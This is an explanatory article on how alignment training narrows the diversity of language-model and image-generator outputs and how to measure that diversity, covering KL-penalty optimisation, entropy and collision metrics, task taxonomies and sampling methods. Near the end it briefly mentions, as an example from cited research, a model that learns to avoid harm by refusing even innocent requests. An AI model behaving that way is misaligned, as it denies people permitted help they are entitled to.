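# Measuring the Diversity of Text and Image Generators After Alignment Training

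## What output diversity is and why alignment training can reduce it

Output diversity is the variation among the texts or images that a generative model produces. Language models and image generators often return similar results when users repeat a request, and alignment training, which makes the models helpful, appears to be one reason. This similarity does little harm when a request has one right answer, but it matters more for stories, pictures, simulated survey answers and hard problems where trying several different approaches helps. Diversity is difficult to measure because two people can compare different features of the same outputs and disagree about how varied the outputs are.

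A very small request already raises the problem. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several versions of the language model Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model had learned only to continue text. The others had also gone through alignment training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences. The base model's answers lay fairly close to an even spread, with 7 the most common. The aligned versions favoured 7 much more strongly, and one gave it most of the time. Ten draws from each kind of model might look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

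| Model | Ten answers | Different answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 7, 0, 9, 5, 7, 1, 4, 8, 2 | 9 | 2 of 10 |
| Aligned | 7, 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 8 of 10 |

"Less diverse" could mean that the second row has fewer different numbers, or that one number appears much more often than the others. It can mean more things when the outputs are longer. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four aligned models, using five wordings of the request. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. Two lighthouse stories can differ in almost every sentence, so comparing their words would show plenty of variation even though their settings are the same.

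### Sampling and the stages of training

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program randomly draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one token is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is twice as likely at temperature 2 and 16 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always draws the most likely token. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, get their variation mainly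 from the random noise that each picture starts with.

Training sets the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains this model on requests paired with example answers. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also use scores from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

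*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows an open model family, Olmo 3, through these stages. The base model was trained on about six trillion tokens. One line of the family was then trained on about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples and 200,000 preference pairs, followed by a round of reinforcement learning. Each stage can shift probability from some answers to others. When the outputs concentrate on a few of the answers the model could give, researchers call this mode collapse, a mode being a peak in a distribution.

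### Where the variation lies

An output set is the group of outputs that a researcher draws for one prompt. Within-prompt diversity is the variation inside that set, and across-prompt diversity is the variation among outputs for different prompts. These two kinds of diversity can differ in the same model. For example, a model may give each prompt a different answer but repeat that answer every time it receives the prompt. Another model may vary its answers to each prompt but open all of them with the same phrase, whatever the prompt.

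Ecologists make a similar separation. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains it with a forest sampled in plots. The total diversity of species equals the average diversity within a plot multiplied by a factor for the differences between plots. For a generator, prompts take the place of plots. If a model gives ten identical answers to one prompt and ten copies of a different answer to another, the within-prompt diversity is 1, the between-prompt factor is 2, and the total diversity is 2.

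A second distinction is between form diversity, which is variation in how something is said or drawn, and content diversity, which is variation in what is said or shown. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction as a formula. The probability of a text y is the sum, over all meanings z, of R(z) × Q(y | z), where R gives the probability of the meaning and Q the probability of the wording given that meaning. Training can narrow R, Q or both.

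Researchers often measure diversity of content with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained encoder assigns to texts or images so that similar items lie close together. The average distance between all pairs in a set of outputs serves as a diversity score, which is 0 when the outputs are identical. Karouzos and colleagues found that in some cases alignment training made the wording more varied while the average distance between embeddings fell.

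### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared concepts of diversity across fields from ecology to energy policy and found that they used combinations of the same three properties. Variety is the number of kinds present in a collection. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. A collection becomes more diverse when any one of these increases and the other two stay the same.

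None of the three properties is enough on its own. In Stirling's example, twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, even though the beetles have more variety. An electricity supply that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones. Disparity also affects the count of kinds, since someone must first decide which differences are large enough to make a separate kind. For example, the count depends on whether a story about a lighthouse keeper called Mara is treated as different from one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely sound way, because someone else could reasonably weight them differently.

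Variety and balance do combine neatly in a quantity called entropy. If a fraction p of the items belongs to a given kind, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the kinds and ln is the natural logarithm. It measures how uncertain one would be about the kind of an item drawn at random, in units called nats. Take ten apples, nine red and one green. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, a figure that means little to most readers. Its exponential is easier to interpret: e^0.325 = 1.38. This is the effective number of colours, the number of equally common colours that would give the same entropy. Five red apples and five green ones have an effective number of exactly 2, and ten red ones have 1. The invented answers in the table above come to 8.7 effective numbers for the base model and 1.9 for the aligned one.

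Other formulas weigh rare kinds differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses the inverse of the probability that two independent draws are of the same kind. For the apples, that probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and its inverse is 1.22, which is lower than 1.38 because the single green apple counts for less. Neither figure measures disparity, so nine red apples and one bicycle would score the same as nine red apples and one green apple.

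### Why training on preferences can narrow outputs

Training a language model only to maximize reward does nothing to encourage varied output. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that placing all probability on the highest-scoring answer is then an optimal solution. Even when several answers tie for the top score, placing all probability on one of them earns the same expected reward as spreading it among them.

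Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π₀(y) for the probability of output y in the base model, π(y) for its probability after training and R(y) for its reward. (In practice the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the algebra is the same.) Training then seeks to maximise

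Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can bring no gain, so R(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] must have the same value for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

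π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β).

Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and a common factor makes the total one.

The exponential has large effects. Suppose a request has two answers, equally likely in the base model, and the reward of one exceeds that of the other by 1. The odds between them after training are exp(1/β):

| β | Odds for the better-scoring answer | Its share | Effective number of answers |
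|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 1.0005 |

Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two answers earn equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. An answer 15 times rarer than one with the same reward remains 15 times rarer. The paper also shows that when the rarer answer earns the higher reward, exactly one value of β makes the two equally likely. The rarer answer is more likely only when β is below that value.

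### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Rewards in preference tuning come from people who disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, examined how the optimal trained model reflects that disagreement. Under the standard Bradley–Terry reward model, if a fraction p of raters prefers one answer to another, the reward gap between the two is ln[p / (1 − p)]. If 80% prefer one answer, the odds among raters are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. When the two answers are equally likely in the base model, the formula above gives the trained model odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1, these match the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55% majority becomes about 88% at this β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of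 β between 0.01 and 0.1.

The result applies to trivial choices as well as contested opinions. If raters split over two synonyms, the less popular word nearly disappears at the optimum. Some of this sharpening may be welcome, because raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Whether the lost answers were worth keeping depends on what kinds of variation people want for the task.

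For a fixed reward, a larger KL penalty brings the optimum back towards the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless blame the penalty for the loss of diversity. The problem is that one coefficient controls both an entropy term, which favours spread, and a cross-entropy term, which favours outputs that are already likely under the base model. A developer who wants more spread must therefore also accept a stronger pull towards the base model. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each term its own coefficient. With the entropy coefficient at 1, the 80–20 split among raters stays 80–20 in the outputs, provided the answers were equally likely before training.

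### Other causes

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, and some training, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, has no KL penalty. The steps taken during training also affect the result. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner in which the size of each update depends on how common an answer already is. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.4. Both correct answers earn the same reward, 0.4 above the average, but the first receives an update of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the more common answer pulls further ahead even though it is no better.

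Raters may also favour the more typical of two equally good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct and found that raters scored the more typical text as more helpful, measuring typicality by the text's probability in a base model. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of that probability, the optimum raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the weight on the penalty for departing from the base model. With α equal to β, odds of 3 to 1 between two equally good answers become 9 to 1. This would fit the random-number example, where 7 was already the base model's most likely answer.

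Supervised fine-tuning can narrow outputs even without a reward, because the model learns how varied its examples are as well as how good they are. Springer and colleagues found that models that fit a narrow set of instruction data more closely produced less varied content, and that adding more such examples reduced the variation further. Karouzos and colleagues link an early loss of diversity in one line of Olmo 3 models to fine-tuning on answers from only two other models. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect, however. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on real people's survey answers, diversity moved towards the human level as the amount of data grew.

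The lighthouse stories show how hard it can be to trace a habit to its cause. Hamilton and Mimno picked out 11 words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", and found at least one of them in 88.3% of the generated stories. In the data used for Olmo 3's alignment training, only 3.8% of stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites this work as tracing the pattern to its source documents, but Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the data cannot explain their dominance. They leave open whether alignment training favours such stories because the stories avoid copyrighted characters and adult content.

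## Deciding which variation is wanted

A diversity score depends on which differences between outputs someone chose to count. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots could differ, but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and the researcher was unsure whether to call the stories similar. If ten such stories had ten different plots, their effective number would be 10 when counting plots and 1 when counting names. Both figures would be correct, but a developer could not determine from either one whether the model needs fixing.

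The researchers in the interviews had no shared way of measuring spread or similarity in text. Reif and colleagues conclude that people have to work out what varies, and what should vary, before an automatic score can mean much. The researchers' needs also differed. Two worked on creative writing and wanted to offer users a range of story directions, one wanted outputs that matched those of real people, and some who were building systems for the public saw randomness as a liability. Ten of the 13 were PhD students, so the interviews cannot show how common each need is.

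### Three standards

The diversity of a set of outputs can be judged by three standards. Perceived diversity is how varied people judge the set to be. Wanted diversity is the variation people say they want for the task. The third standard is a match with a human population, such as survey respondents. A set can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

On factual questions, people can perceive diversity that they don't want. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, drew five responses per question to a set of questions with one correct answer. When they raised the temperature or asked for different responses, the models gave about two different answers per question on average. If two responses name different winners of the same prize, a reader can see the difference, but at most one of them is right.

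The diversity a user wants can also conflict with the spread in a population. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) collected 201 short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three other language models labelled them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.726 for a female nurse and 0.017 for a male one. Men are also a minority of nurses in the United States, so a model that matched the workforce would still write mostly about women. A publisher who wanted equal numbers of men and women would reject that model's stories.

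The question put to raters determines whether they judge perceived diversity or a match with a reference, as two studies of images show. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), people saw two grids of four images and chose the more varied one. In *RA-ClipScore* (2026), 29 people chose which of two sets of nine images was closer in diversity to nine training images. If the training images all showed an object in the middle of a plain background, a set with many positions and backgrounds would win on the first question but lose on the second.

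### What should vary in each kind of task

Jain and colleagues sorted text tasks into eight classes according to which differences between outputs matter. They started from the idea that two outputs are functionally equivalent when a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. What a user would gain depends on the request, so each class has its own rule for judging equivalence.

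| Class | Example request | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method |
| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or strategy |
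| Factual enquiry | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a five-sentence story about a boy and his dog | Creative elements such as plot, setting, genre and tone |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The view or perspective |

In the divisor problem, the answer should stay fixed across responses, but the method may vary. One solution lists the divisors: 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196. Another factorises 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplies (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). Both reach 9, and a student may learn from seeing both. A third response that reached 8 would add unwanted variation, because its answer would be wrong.

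People can apply the classes fairly consistently. Two of the paper's authors independently sorted 200 prompts from three datasets and disagreed on 11, which they settled by discussion. Six prompts did not fit, because they were not in English or referred to a missing document. Language models were less reliable. Three commercial models matched the human classification on 82% to 86% of prompts, and two smaller open models matched it on 56% and 46%.

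The taxonomy's classes do not distinguish variation for one person comparing several outputs from variation for many people who each see one. In one of the advice requests, a parent asks for only one name for an Indian son, because several options cause anxiety. The taxonomy treats the answers "Kabir" and "Rohan" as different. This parent has no use for the second name, but variation could still help if many parents send the same request and each receives one answer.

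Jain and colleagues also tested whether people notice the differences that the taxonomy picks out. Twenty-two professional data labellers each marked the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half followed a general instruction to mark a pair as different if a user would probably find the difference meaningful. The other half saw the taxonomy's rule for each pair's class of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Within each group, the labellers agreed 90% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67. Agreement was lowest for creative writing, at 74%.

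The results leave out problems with one solution, because several labellers did not know enough mathematics to follow the responses. The labellers also judged only whether responses differed, not which differences they would want, so the study is evidence about perceived diversity. The decision that stories should vary in plot and facts should not vary at all comes from the taxonomy. Few people would dispute it for those two classes, but it is less obvious how many "factual perspectives" an encyclopedia answer should offer.

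### Matching a target

When a model stands in for a group of people, the group's own variation can serve as the target. Skobelev and colleagues compare the two using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. They divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, or calibrated to it. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, which they call mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the target, or over-dispersed.

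Take a survey question with three possible answers. The figures are invented:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Collision probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 1 |
| Model that is too uniform | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.665 | 1.75 |
| Model that is too varied | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.88 |
| Model that reverses the answers | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 1 |

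The last row shows a limit of the ratio, because this model has exactly the right amount of variation but its most common answer is the wrong option. Matching the full distribution is a stronger requirement, since a model close to the target must also have nearly the right diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1.

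Skobelev and colleagues took human survey answers from the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the international World Values Survey. They grouped respondents by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and set a separate target for each question and group with at least 60 respondents. The General Social Survey alone gave 18,270 targets. They gave four small models that had already gone through alignment training a description of the group, the question and the possible answers. One model started with the ratio closest to 1. The other three had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 across the surveys, so they offered roughly one-third to two-thirds of the human effective number of answers.

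The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. With fewer examples, the ratio could move further from 1. The model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before coming back down. These are medians, so the ratios for individual questions and groups could still be far from 1. The targets are also unweighted, so they describe the survey respondents, who may differ from the population as a whole.

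Over-dispersion also appeared in a second test, on programming problems. The target was the set of human-submitted Python programs that had been accepted as correct. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the structure of the programs in pairs. Before fine-tuning, the four models had median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human programs, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. After fine-tuning, all four ratios moved closer to 1. The models' programs only had to be valid Python, not correct, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

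The right amount of variation depends on the target, which someone has to choose. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) defines the goal for both text and images as closer agreement with the distribution of real data relevant to the task. For the nurse stories, the relevant data could be the present workforce, the nurses in published fiction or the readers of the stories, and each would give a different target.

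### Who decides

In practice, whoever designs the preference data often decides which variation is wanted. The writer Gwern objects to this in the essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, arguing that most researchers in preference learning try to predict what is popular on average and treat disagreement between people as noise. Benchmarks then score each output separately, so a model's score doesn't drop if it gives everyone the same thing. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer rhyming poems and 40 prefer free verse. A developer who scores one poem at a time by average approval will always choose rhyme. A set containing both kinds would give all 100 readers something they like, but scores for single poems can't measure that.

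The majority effect that Slocum and colleagues derived supports this argument. However, a careless rater's votes do not represent a neglected taste. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) limits the problem to cases where a design or evaluation process excludes or weakens disagreement that is relevant to the task. Developers then need a reason other than the vote count for treating a particular disagreement as relevant.

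Rios-Sialer would let the people a system affects decide which variation is wanted. In this framework, a community names the features that matter to it, and a scoring rule for each feature gives every text a value from 0 to 1. Several communities can score the same outputs differently. The case for this is clearest where outsiders may miss a difference. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which concerns the Hakka language, warns that an AI service can increase the amount of content in a marginalised language while favouring one variety of it. The paper recommends asking whose preferences decide what counts as appropriate language, and separating changes that users requested from changes that the system imposed.

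Community choice has its own difficulties. Rios-Sialer acknowledges that it is unclear who should define the features, and that some minority groups prefer not to be visible. The nurse experiment does not test community participation, because the researcher chose its four features (male nurse, female nurse, different-sex couple and same-sex couple). The choice of features also affects the measured diversity, because the framework turns the features' average scores into shares and calculates an effective number from them. If every story had a female nurse in a different-sex couple, those two features would each have a share of one half, and the effective number would be 2. Separate calculations for the nurse's gender and the type of couple would each give 1, which better describes a set with no variation in either.

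### When narrow outputs are acceptable

Some variation is unwelcome to almost everyone. Rios-Sialer wants AI safety research to treat lost diversity as a central problem, but still counts the removal of toxic outputs as healthy mode collapse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that mode collapse can help or harm depending on the case, which makes it harder to address.

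*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that narrow outputs may be safer when a model's job is to predict what humans would say. The argument depends on the direction of the KL divergence between the distribution of human text, H, and the model's distribution, M. Pretraining reduces KL(H‖M), the average of ln(H/M) over human text, which penalises the model for giving low probability to things people say. If human approval reflects how likely a person would be to say something, RLHF instead reduces KL(M‖H), the average of ln(M/H) over the model's own outputs, which penalises the model for saying things people would not say.

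For example, suppose half of all people answer a question with A and half with B. A broad model gives A and B 45% each and spends the remaining 10% on an answer that no human would give. A narrow model always answers A. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Model | KL(H‖M) | KL(M‖H) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: 45% A, 45% B, 10% neither | 0.105 | Infinite |
| Narrow: 100% A | Infinite | 0.693 |

The broad model scores better on the first measure, and the narrow one on the second. If a system relies on the model to stay within what a human might say, the stray 10% could be a serious problem, and losing answer B may be acceptable. In a simulated survey, losing B would ruin the result. The argument therefore supports narrow outputs only where an answer no human would give does more harm than a missing human one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also treats mode collapse as a possible sign that RLHF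 changes models in other, more troubling ways, and gives the example of a model that learns to avoid harm by refusing even innocent requests.

### Two specifications

A short specification can record these choices before anyone calculates a score. For images, people may want unequal proportions, as Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025) found in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*. The two specifications below are invented examples.

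| | Text task | Image task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A five-sentence story about a boy and his dog | A photograph of a nurse at work, for a recruitment leaflet |
| Who uses the variation | One teacher, choosing from ten stories | Many readers, who see ten pictures together |
| Must stay the same | Five sentences, with the boy and dog at the centre | One adult, recognisable as a nurse, in a realistic photograph |
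| Should vary | Plot, setting and names | Gender, age and place of work |
| Does not count | Synonyms and changes in word order | Small changes in pose, lighting or background detail |
| Standard | Wanted diversity: no two stories share a plot, and no name appears more than twice | A chosen target: five men and five women, with seven nurses in hospitals and three elsewhere |
| Who decides | The teacher | The hospital, after consulting its nurses |

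Ten stories about Joe and Fido with ten different plots would meet the first specification on plot and fail it on names.

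## Drawing samples that can be compared

A teacher who wants ten stories about a boy and his dog can send the same request ten times, or ask once for ten different stories. The two methods usually give different amounts of variation, even with the same model. Temperature, the format of the request and the number of stories also affect the result. A diversity score therefore describes a model together with a way of sampling from it. A careful comparison follows five steps:

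1. Choose prompts that have several good answers.
2. Fix the number of outputs per prompt.
3. Fix the decoding settings, such as temperature, that control the random draws.
4. Record the exact format of the request and of the answer.
5. Repeat the sampling to estimate the error.

### Prompts and set sizes

Prompts should have more than one good answer, since otherwise they cannot reveal a loss of wanted diversity. They should also resemble the use that the score is meant to describe. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) used 31 short requests, such as one to name a tree. One-word answers are easy to compare but reveal little about stories. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected requests for fiction from a collection of real conversations. Benchmarks such as NoveltyBench offer ready-made prompts. Researchers should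 choose the prompts before they see any outputs, because afterwards they could easily pick ones on which a particular model repeats itself.

The number of outputs can change the score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and a second with probability 0.1. The chance that n draws miss the second answer is 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that they miss the first is 0.1ⁿ. The expected number of different answers is therefore 2 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ.

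| Draws | Expected different answers | Expected effective number in the sample | Expected share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 0.18 |

The last column stays constant because any two draws have the same chance, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, of giving different answers. An average over pairs is therefore safer than a count when sets differ in size, although a small set still gives a noisier average.

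*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) shows how much set size can matter. With one prompt, Llama 8B covered 48% of the valid answers to simple questions when it gave up to ten answers, and 89% when it gave up to fifty. With another version of the prompt, it covered 43% and 72%. The gap between the two prompts grew from less than 5 points to almost 17.

The right set size depends on the purpose. If a user will see ten stories, the relevant score is for sets of ten, while human raters can compare only a few long texts at once. If existing sets differ in size, a researcher can take random subsets of the larger ones to match the smallest.

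### Why prompts are the unit of error

If a researcher draws ten stories for each of 50 prompts, each prompt contributes one score, the diversity of its ten stories. The 500 stories are not independent, because some prompts leave more room for variation than others, and this affects all ten of their stories. Comparing the stories for each prompt in pairs makes the sample look even larger, with 45 pairs per prompt and 2,250 in total, but the pairs are not independent either, because each story appears in nine of them.

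Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If the researcher draws R separate sets for each of n prompts and averages their scores, the standard error of the overall average is

√[(V₁ + V₂ / R) / n],

where V₁ is the variance of the true scores between prompts and V₂ is the average variance between sets for the same prompt. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. With both variances at 0.04 (an invented value), the standard errors are:

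| Prompts | Sets of ten per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.028 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.028 |

Here, doubling the number of prompts to 100 helps as much as drawing an unlimited number of sets for the original 50. Drawing more than one set per prompt is still useful, because we can't estimate V₁ and V₂ separately from a single set per prompt.

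Several wordings of one request also belong in one group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. When two models receive the same prompts, a researcher can reduce the error by subtracting their scores prompt by prompt. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have with separate prompts.

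### Temperature and other settings

Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, tested the effect of temperature on six early language models. Each model answered three questions ten times, and each answer had to list three items, such as influential people of the nineteenth century. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average number of different people among a model's 30 items from 4.3 to 7.8. The count rose from 5.7 to 11.0 for television series and from 5.2 to 9.8 for cities. A researcher who sampled an aligned model at 0.3 and its base model at 1.0 could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of alignment training. Because the study used only three questions and early models, it cannot show how large the effect is for other questions or newer models.

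Very high temperatures can add variation by making the text worse. Geng and colleagues counted only outputs that passed a quality threshold and measured their variation with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs from how similar they are. For stories by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average score was 5.25 at temperature 1. It was 0.44 at temperature 3, with each draw limited to the 20 most likely tokens. A prompt with at least one acceptable story scores 1 or more, so more than half of the prompts must have had none.

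Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Researchers should fix these settings too, but some providers do not allow it, in which case researchers can only record them. The closed models that Geng and colleagues tested did not accept changes to temperature in thinking mode, in which a model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, users cannot switch off thinking in these models or supply the opening words of a reply.

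### The format of the request and the answer

Chat services wrap each request in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's reply begin. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared this full template with the bare request, using five aligned models and nine tasks. Outputs were more diverse with the bare request in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B on one story-completion task, the average distance between embeddings doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant also reduced diversity. Raising the temperature had less effect under the full template.

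If a base model receives bare text and an aligned model receives a template, the difference in their diversity reflects both the training and the format. Running the aligned model with and without the template shows how much the format contributes.

However, the bare request can make answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template. Removing it at test time cut accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 24%. A copy trained and tested without a template reached 44%, so the loss probably came from the mismatch between training and testing.

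The answer format also affects diversity. Parikh asked 44 models to pick any word, four times each. In plain chat, 41% of the answers were "serendipity". When the models were asked to answer in JSON, that share rose to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in plain chat but chose it every time in JSON.

Across all 31 prompts, the ratio of different answers to samples for each model was nearly the same in plain chat (0.42) and JSON (0.39). JSON mainly made the models agree more with one another, which a study of a single model could miss.

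### Separate draws and lists

Outputs from separate requests are independent of each other. When a model lists several answers in one response, each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeating them. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Two separate requests would produce different answers only 18% of the time, but if asked for two different answers in one request, the model might give both every time. The list would show that the model can produce the second answer, but not how rarely a user who asks once would get it.

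Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared separate draws with lists on school mathematics problems, where solutions could differ but the final answer was fixed. For Qwen3-8B, distinct word sequences made up 44.5% of all sequences in separate draws and 73.1% in lists.

Part of this gap may come from the number of solutions, which averaged 4.2 in separate draws and 2.8 in lists. Smaller sets tend to score higher on this measure. For example, two identical solutions with no internal repetition score 50%, and five identical ones score 20%. Longer texts also tend to lower the score. But set size cannot explain the whole gap. In a third method, the researchers showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for one more each time. This produced 4.9 solutions on average and still scored 63.4%.

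A study can also mix the two methods. The 30 items per question in *Growing a Tail* came from ten separate responses of three items each, so they are not 30 independent draws.

### Default and requested diversity

Drawing separate outputs for an ordinary request measures a model's default diversity, the variation it produces without special instructions. Requested diversity is the variation it can produce when a user asks for a list, varied answers or a particular kind of answer.

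The sampling method can change how models rank on diversity. In the method that Geng and colleagues propose, the model lists options for one decision at a time, such as a story's setting, and a random number generator outside the model picks one. On open-ended chat requests, with 256 outputs per prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's outputs were 7.1 times as diverse with this method as with ordinary sampling. When Opus 4.8 made the choices itself, diversity fell by about half. In the Qwen 3.5 family, models that followed instructions better tended to give less varied outputs on these requests with ordinary sampling, but more varied outputs with the new method.

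Simply instructing a model to be diverse is less dependable. When Yun and colleagues added such an instruction to the chat template of a small Llama model, the entropy of its travel recommendations rose from 2.10 to 3.51, but the entropy of its book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

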